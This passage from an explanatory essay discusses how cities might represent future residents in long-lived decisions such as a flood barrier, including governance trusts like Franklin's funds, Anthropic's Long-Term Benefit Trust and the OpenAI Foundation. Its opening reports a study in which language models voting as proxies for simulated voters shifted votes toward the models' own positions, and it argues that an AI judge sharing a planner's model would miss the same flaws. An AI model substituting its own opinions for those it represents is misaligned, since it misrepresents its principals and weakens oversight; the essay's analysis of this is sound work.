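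*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

Here *u*₀ is the score for the first five years, and α (alpha) works like the discount factor in reinforcement learning, so a value close to 1 favours the long term. The trustee voted yes if *U* was higher for yes.

On topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, long-term voting usually moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested policies, the votes moved towards the position the model took when it had no voter to represent.

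| Votes that matched the model's own position on contested policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| Republican voters, average of the models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic voters, average of the models | 92% | 86% |

The models' positions tended to be liberal, so the votes cast on behalf of Republicans changed most. Votes on behalf of people earning under $50,000 also changed much more than those on behalf of people earning over $100,000. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. A trustee may reasonably disagree with the person it represents, but here the disagreements followed the model's opinions.

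Fulay and colleagues point out that the voters were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the votes served them. The models are also old now. But each company's larger model shifted more than its smaller one on contested policies, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

A stand-in for the residents of 2110 would be harder to check. The researchers could measure the drift because they had delegate votes for comparison, but people who do not exist yet have no opinions to predict. If 92 of 100 simulated residents supported the barrier, the apparent landslide might be one model's opinion repeated 92 times.

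The stand-in's approval is worth even less if an AI also chose the barrier. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the planner's proposal is sound. If an independent judge approves 90% of sound proposals and 30% of bad ones, the judge's approval raises that chance to 96%. A stand-in built on the planner's model would miss many of the same flaws as the planner. If it approves 95% of sound proposals and 85% of bad ones, its approval raises the chance only to 91%.

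An objection from the same stand-in would lower the chance to 75%, because it so rarely objects. The authority can therefore use a stand-in to look for problems, with engineers checking each one, but should not treat its approval as future people's consent. If it did, one developer's training choices could shape both the proposal and what counts as the consent of the people who must live with it.

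### What a representative could do about the barrier

Before the official signs, a representative of later residents could make the city state openly which costs it is leaving them. The cheaper £1.5bn barrier saves present taxpayers £500m, but there is a 40% chance that it will need raising in year 30 for £2bn, so the expected bill is £800m. The representative could ask the city to put £442m of the saving into a protected fund, which would grow to £800m by then at 2% a year after inflation. Present taxpayers would keep the other £58m. The fund would cover only two-fifths of the bill if the barrier needed raising, but later residents could spend the money on something else if it did not.

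The representative could also object to pure time preference in the discount rate, although the Treasury would still set the rate.

Letting the representative delay approval once, for up to three months, would give them some leverage. At the earlier estimate of £19m a year, a three-month delay would cost about £5m, and an independent engineer could use the time to check the soil survey. A veto would be much more dangerous, because it would let someone whom voters cannot remove leave today's residents without a flood defence.

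The representative's work would continue after construction. At hearings on new homes behind the barrier, the representative could answer the housebuilders on behalf of the people who would live there during a flood in 2080. Following the Japanese experiments, they could also ask councillors to explain each large approval in a letter to the residents of 2060. The authority should notify the representative whenever a review trigger fires, and publish its answer to any objection.

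Representatives also leave office. If each served seven years, as the Welsh Commissioner does, about 14 people would hold the post during the barrier's life. Each would need access to the original file and would have to add any objections to it. A later government might also abolish the post, as Israel's parliament did with a similar one. The city could prepare for that by naming a second body, such as its public auditor, to take over the representative's right to attend reviews and see the evidence.

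## Setting up a trust or foundation to keep watch

A council that creates a representative for later residents can abolish the post at its next meeting. The city could make that harder by giving the job, and the money to do it, to a separate legal body. In a *trust*, trustees hold money or other property and must use it according to a founding document called the trust deed. A *foundation* is usually an organisation with its own board and charter. Either can outlive everyone who set it up, so the founders have to decide in advance what the strangers who later run it must do and what happens if they don't.

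| Choice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A narrow one becomes pointless when circumstances change, and a vague one justifies anything |
| Appointment and removal | One politician or firm picks every trustee, or nobody can remove an idle one |
| Terms | Trustees leave before they understand the job, or stay until they stop asking questions |
| Money | The organisation under scrutiny controls the budget |
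| Information | Trustees see only what that organisation sends them |
| Power to act | Trustees can do nothing, or obstruct so much that somebody abolishes the body |
| Enforcement | Nobody has the right to sue trustees who neglect the purpose |
| Amendment and ending | Nobody can correct a mistake, or the people whom the body restrains can close it |

### Trusts that serve a purpose

Most private trusts benefit particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren, who can sue a trustee for misusing the money. A *purpose trust* serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so nobody automatically has the right to sue. For that reason, English courts have mostly refused to recognise such trusts for about two centuries. The few exceptions, such as trusts to look after a grave or a pet, generally can't last longer than 21 years. The law also limits how long the dead can control property,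 because later generations may have better uses for it.

A 21-year trust would be little use to the city. If it began in 2027, it would end in 2048, with a 77% chance that no severe storm had yet tested the barrier.

Charities are the main exception. A charitable trust in England can last for ever, and the Attorney General and the Charity Commission can enforce its purpose. A trust that monitored flood defences would probably qualify, because the repair of "sea-banks" is among the good causes listed in a 1601 statute that still influences the legal meaning of charity. If the trust's purpose became impossible or badly outdated, a court or the commission could redirect the money to a similar one. The trust could pay for inspections throughout the barrier's life. However, a new charitable trust can generally save up its income for only 21 years, so it would be poorly suited to holding the 40-year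 gate fund, which grows by reinvesting interest.

In many US states, a noncharitable purpose trust ends after 21 years. Delaware lets one continue indefinitely and allows the trust deed to name someone who can enforce it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes two noncharitable purpose trusts that control companies. One has held all the voting shares of the clothing firm Patagonia since 2022, and the other elects most of Anthropic's directors.

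### Benjamin Franklin's 200-year funds

Both of those trusts are too young to show whether a purpose can survive for a century, but Benjamin Franklin's are old enough. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Each city had to lend the money at 5% a year to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. A borrower could have up to £60, needed two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan, and repaid a tenth of it each year with interest. The managers then lent the repayments to new borrowers.

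Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century (£1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ £131,500). The city would spend £100,000 of that on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years. That £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000, which the city and state would share.

| | Franklin's projection, at $4.44 to the pound | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | $582,000 | About $391,000 | About $90,000 |
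| After 200 years | $18m | Nearly $5m | About $2m |

Boston's fund grew by about 4.6% a year in its first century and Philadelphia's by about 3%, which left Boston with more than four times as much money.

Franklin's calculation assumed that every pound was always out on loan, that every borrower repaid, and that running the fund cost nothing. But factories replaced apprenticeships, so fewer young tradesmen qualified for a loan, and Philadelphia's managers were slow to collect overdue debts. Boston's managers put much of the money with an insurance company that paid compound interest, so their fund did better partly because they largely stopped doing what Franklin had asked. Franklin also left out inflation. Prices rose roughly fifteenfold over the two centuries, so even $18m in 1990 would have bought only what $1.2m bought in his day.

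People also went to court over control of Franklin's funds. He had named Boston's selectmen (its elected town officers) and the ministers of three churches to manage the fund there. Boston abolished its selectmen when it became a city in 1822, and a dispute over who had inherited their role reached the state's highest court in 1898. In Philadelphia, Franklin's descendants sued for the money and lost.

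Still, both funds lasted the full 200 years, through a civil war and the Great Depression. Franklin's fame probably helped protect them, since few mayors would want to be known for losing his money, but an obscure flood trust would not have that protection.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its trust in 2023 to help its directors balance profit against the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. For three years the public had only partial descriptions of the trust's rules. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque.

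Four days later Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. It divides control among five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
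| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | The other 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (17 November 2026) keeps these terms. Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They act by choosing directors and giving advice.

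Published accounts differ on who can overrule the trustees. The trust's legal advisers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. Under the October filing, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees who move to a competitor lose their voting stock, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). The filing also includes a warning that owners of Class A shares generally cannot affect the outcome of any stockholder vote, so outside investors should not count on an override to protect them. The trust agreement, now public as an exhibit to the filing,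 is a better source for the exact voting thresholds than the 2023 descriptions.

The people who can overrule the trustees have a lot of money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each co-founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares. Each holding is worth about $18bn at the midpoint of November's proposed price range of $70 to $78, although all seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock.

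The trustees own no stock in the company, Anthropic (2026) said when the economist Ben Bernanke joined them in July. They choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic, and under the original design they serve one-year terms. Of the first five trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah was still there in October 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026 and was no longer on Lichtenberg's list of trustees by October. The trust is supposed to take the longest view in the company, but so far its membership has changed faster than that of a flood authority whose officials stay for five years.

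A trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is empty. In early October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust was entitled to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of those seats had been vacant since May. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

The trust's influence should grow as the founders leave. Their Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. When the founders' share disappears, the board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, a system that firms once used to slow hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls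 powerful AI?*. Under the filing, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose if the trust's special share went away.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the company behind ChatGPT. Fried and Reiter describe the foundation's powers since a 2025 restructuring. It owns 26% of the company and appoints all of its directors. It can veto major transactions and any change to the company's stated purpose, and its safety committee can block company actions that affect safety or security. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

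On paper, the foundation is much more powerful than Anthropic's trust, but it is also much closer to the company. All but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation mostly reviews its own directors' decisions. Anthropic's trustees appoint other people to the board rather than sitting on it themselves.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, the states' chief legal officers, can intervene if the foundation neglects its mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, means or political strength to do so effectively. Voters fill both posts every four years, so the enforcers will keep changing too. The arrangement may not be permanent either. Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

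### Do guardians do too little or too much?

Fried and Reiter call people in these positions "self-appointed mission guardians" because they can override investors but answer only to themselves. The usual criticism is that guardians do too little, since founders, investors and employees with shares all want the company to grow. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much and may harm both the investors and the mission.

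The first case is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it let a group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, though the dispute may not explain all of that loss. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli firm everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

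The second case is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. Fried and Reiter recount that 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned, most of the directors left, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later started competing companies.

Fried and Reiter therefore favour an override, or "kill switch", such as the one a stockholder supermajority holds in the older accounts of Anthropic's trust. It would let investors dismiss guardians who went too far, and the threat of dismissal would discourage most guardians from doing so. Fried and Reiter don't expect investors to use the override when humanity is really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government action.

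Critics reply that guardians matter most when they want something investors oppose, which is when investors would use the override. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this case from the 2023 descriptions and criticized Anthropic for not showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Investors may also disagree with the trustees about whether humanity is in danger, in which case the investors' good intentions would not protect the trust.

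The evidence on both sides is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had such guardians, and two failures are too few to tell how often the arrangement fails. Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes. The claim that OpenAI became less safe is hard to test, because nobody knows what the company would have done under the old board.

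The two failures also give the critics some support. Neither set of guardians faced a formal override, yet both lost, because Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations and OpenAI's employees could leave. Even with full legal protection, guardians may be powerless against people the organisation cannot do without. We can only guess whether a formal override would have led to a calmer ending, since neither company had one and there is no public record of anyone using Anthropic's.

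The critics rely mostly on the wording of rules rather than on what trustees have done. One event that fits their view is a change at Anthropic, which Fried and Reiter cite from a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The company would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable one. The trust's directors evidently didn't prevent this, but they may have agreed that pausing would achieve little if competitors didn't pause too.

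The October filing changes what the two sides are arguing about. Fried and Reiter wrote in May, when published accounts described investors as holding the override. If the founders and employees hold it instead, the trustees have to worry about the people whose work they are supposed to check. Those people know far more about AI models than a pension fund's managers do, and some of them joined Anthropic because they care about safety. But if the founders and staff were united, the trust could not restrain the company even when they were wrong.

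### Too rigid or too easy to capture

The founders of a trust or foundation must decide how easily its deed can be changed. If nobody can change it, later trustees cannot correct the founders' mistakes. A trust set up to help apprentices, for example, may still be looking for them long after apprenticeships have disappeared. But if the deed is easy to change, the people the body is meant to restrain can take control of it or close it.

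A flood trust that ran from 2027 until the end of the barrier's life in 2135 would face 27 city councils, one elected every four years. Suppose each council has a 10% chance of wanting to close the trust for a bad reason, such as pleasing housebuilders. If one council can close the trust alone, there is a 94% chance that one of them will (1 − 0.9²⁷ ≈ 0.94). If two successive councils have to agree, the chance falls to about 21%. The true figure would be higher, because a hostile majority may well win re-election. Requiring two councils to agree also makes it slower to close a trust that should be closed, because the city has to wait for another election.

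The founders can soften this choice by protecting some parts of the deed more than others. The trustees could change their own procedures by a vote of four out of five. A court or the Charity Commission could update the purpose if it no longer made sense. Closing the trust would require the agreement of the two councils. The city should publish all these rules from the start. Secrecy about the thresholds contributed to three years of argument over Anthropic's trust and left trustees and critics without a common way to judge its strength.

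### Watching a company or watching a decision

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation oversee AI companies, which make thousands of decisions about products that nobody has invented yet. Their overseers therefore mostly choose other people and rely on their judgement. A trust for the barrier would oversee one decision, and its trustees could use the forecasts, dates and review triggers on file to check whether the authority was doing what it had promised.

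They would also not face a difficulty that Fried and Reiter stress, because nobody can move the barrier to a competitor. If guardians stop a profitable AI project, by contrast, a rival company may take it up, and the engineers may leave to work on it there.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, lies somewhere in between. In a 2023 amendment to the trust agreement that supports the board, Meta committed to an intention to follow the board's individual content decisions (Oversight Board, 2023). Unlike a promise to develop AI responsibly, a commitment about specific rulings is easy to check, because the post either comes down or stays up.

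A barrier trust could not change how a developer trains its next model, and Anthropic's trustees will never examine the soil on the north bank. The city should therefore not accept a supplier's governance structure as a substitute for its own oversight.

### A trust for the barrier

The deed should name the result the city wants, such as a low risk of flooding for everyone who lives or works behind the barrier, now or later. If its stated purpose were to "maintain the gates", trustees in 2090 might feel obliged to oppose a better defence.

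Five trustees could come from five sources: an engineering institution, a university, a neighbouring flood authority, the city's auditor, and a random draw among residents. Suppose housebuilders have a 20% chance of influencing any one of these choices. If a single body picked all five trustees, the chance that the housebuilders' allies controlled the trust would be 20%. With five independent sources, the chance that their allies hold at least three seats is about 6%. The trustees should not choose their own successors, because a captured majority could keep itself in place indefinitely. The deed should also name a substitute for each source, since at least one will probably be abolished, as Boston's selectmen were.

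Each trustee could serve a single ten-year term, with one term ending every two years. A newcomer would then join colleagues who had served two, four, six and eight years. A court could remove a trustee for neglect or a conflict of interest, but not for an unwelcome opinion.

If the trust needs £500,000 a year for a part-time engineer, legal advice and a small office, about £22m would fund it until 2135 at a return of 2% after inflation. That is roughly 1% of the cost of the barrier, so the trust would be worth the money if it raised the barrier's expected benefits of £2.53bn by about 1%. At the same return, an endowment of £25m would last for ever. But if the return were only 1%, the £22m would run out in 2085, at the end of the average wait for a severe storm. The city should hand over the whole sum when it signs the construction contract, because with yearly grants a council could defund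 the trust without ever voting to close it.

The trustees also need a legal right to the approval file, the original surveys and the result of every gate test, and their engineer should attend the yearly closure. The authority could promise all this in a contract with the trust, signed on the same day as the construction contract. The trustees could then sue if an official ignored a review trigger. They could also hold the second signature on the gate fund, so that nobody could divert the money to a more popular project. They would not need a veto over the barrier itself.

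Publicity would give the trustees some influence at almost no cost. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the company's trustees, and the flood authority could likewise reserve the last pages of its annual report for the barrier's trustees.

Trustees can also become idle. The Charity Commission could act against them, but it oversees about 170,000 charities and might not notice. The deed should therefore require them to publish each year what they inspected, what they objected to and how the authority replied. Residents and journalists could then see if the trustees had gone years without asking a question. If two councils voted to close the trust, the remaining money should go to another flood charity, so that no council could use it to balance its budget.
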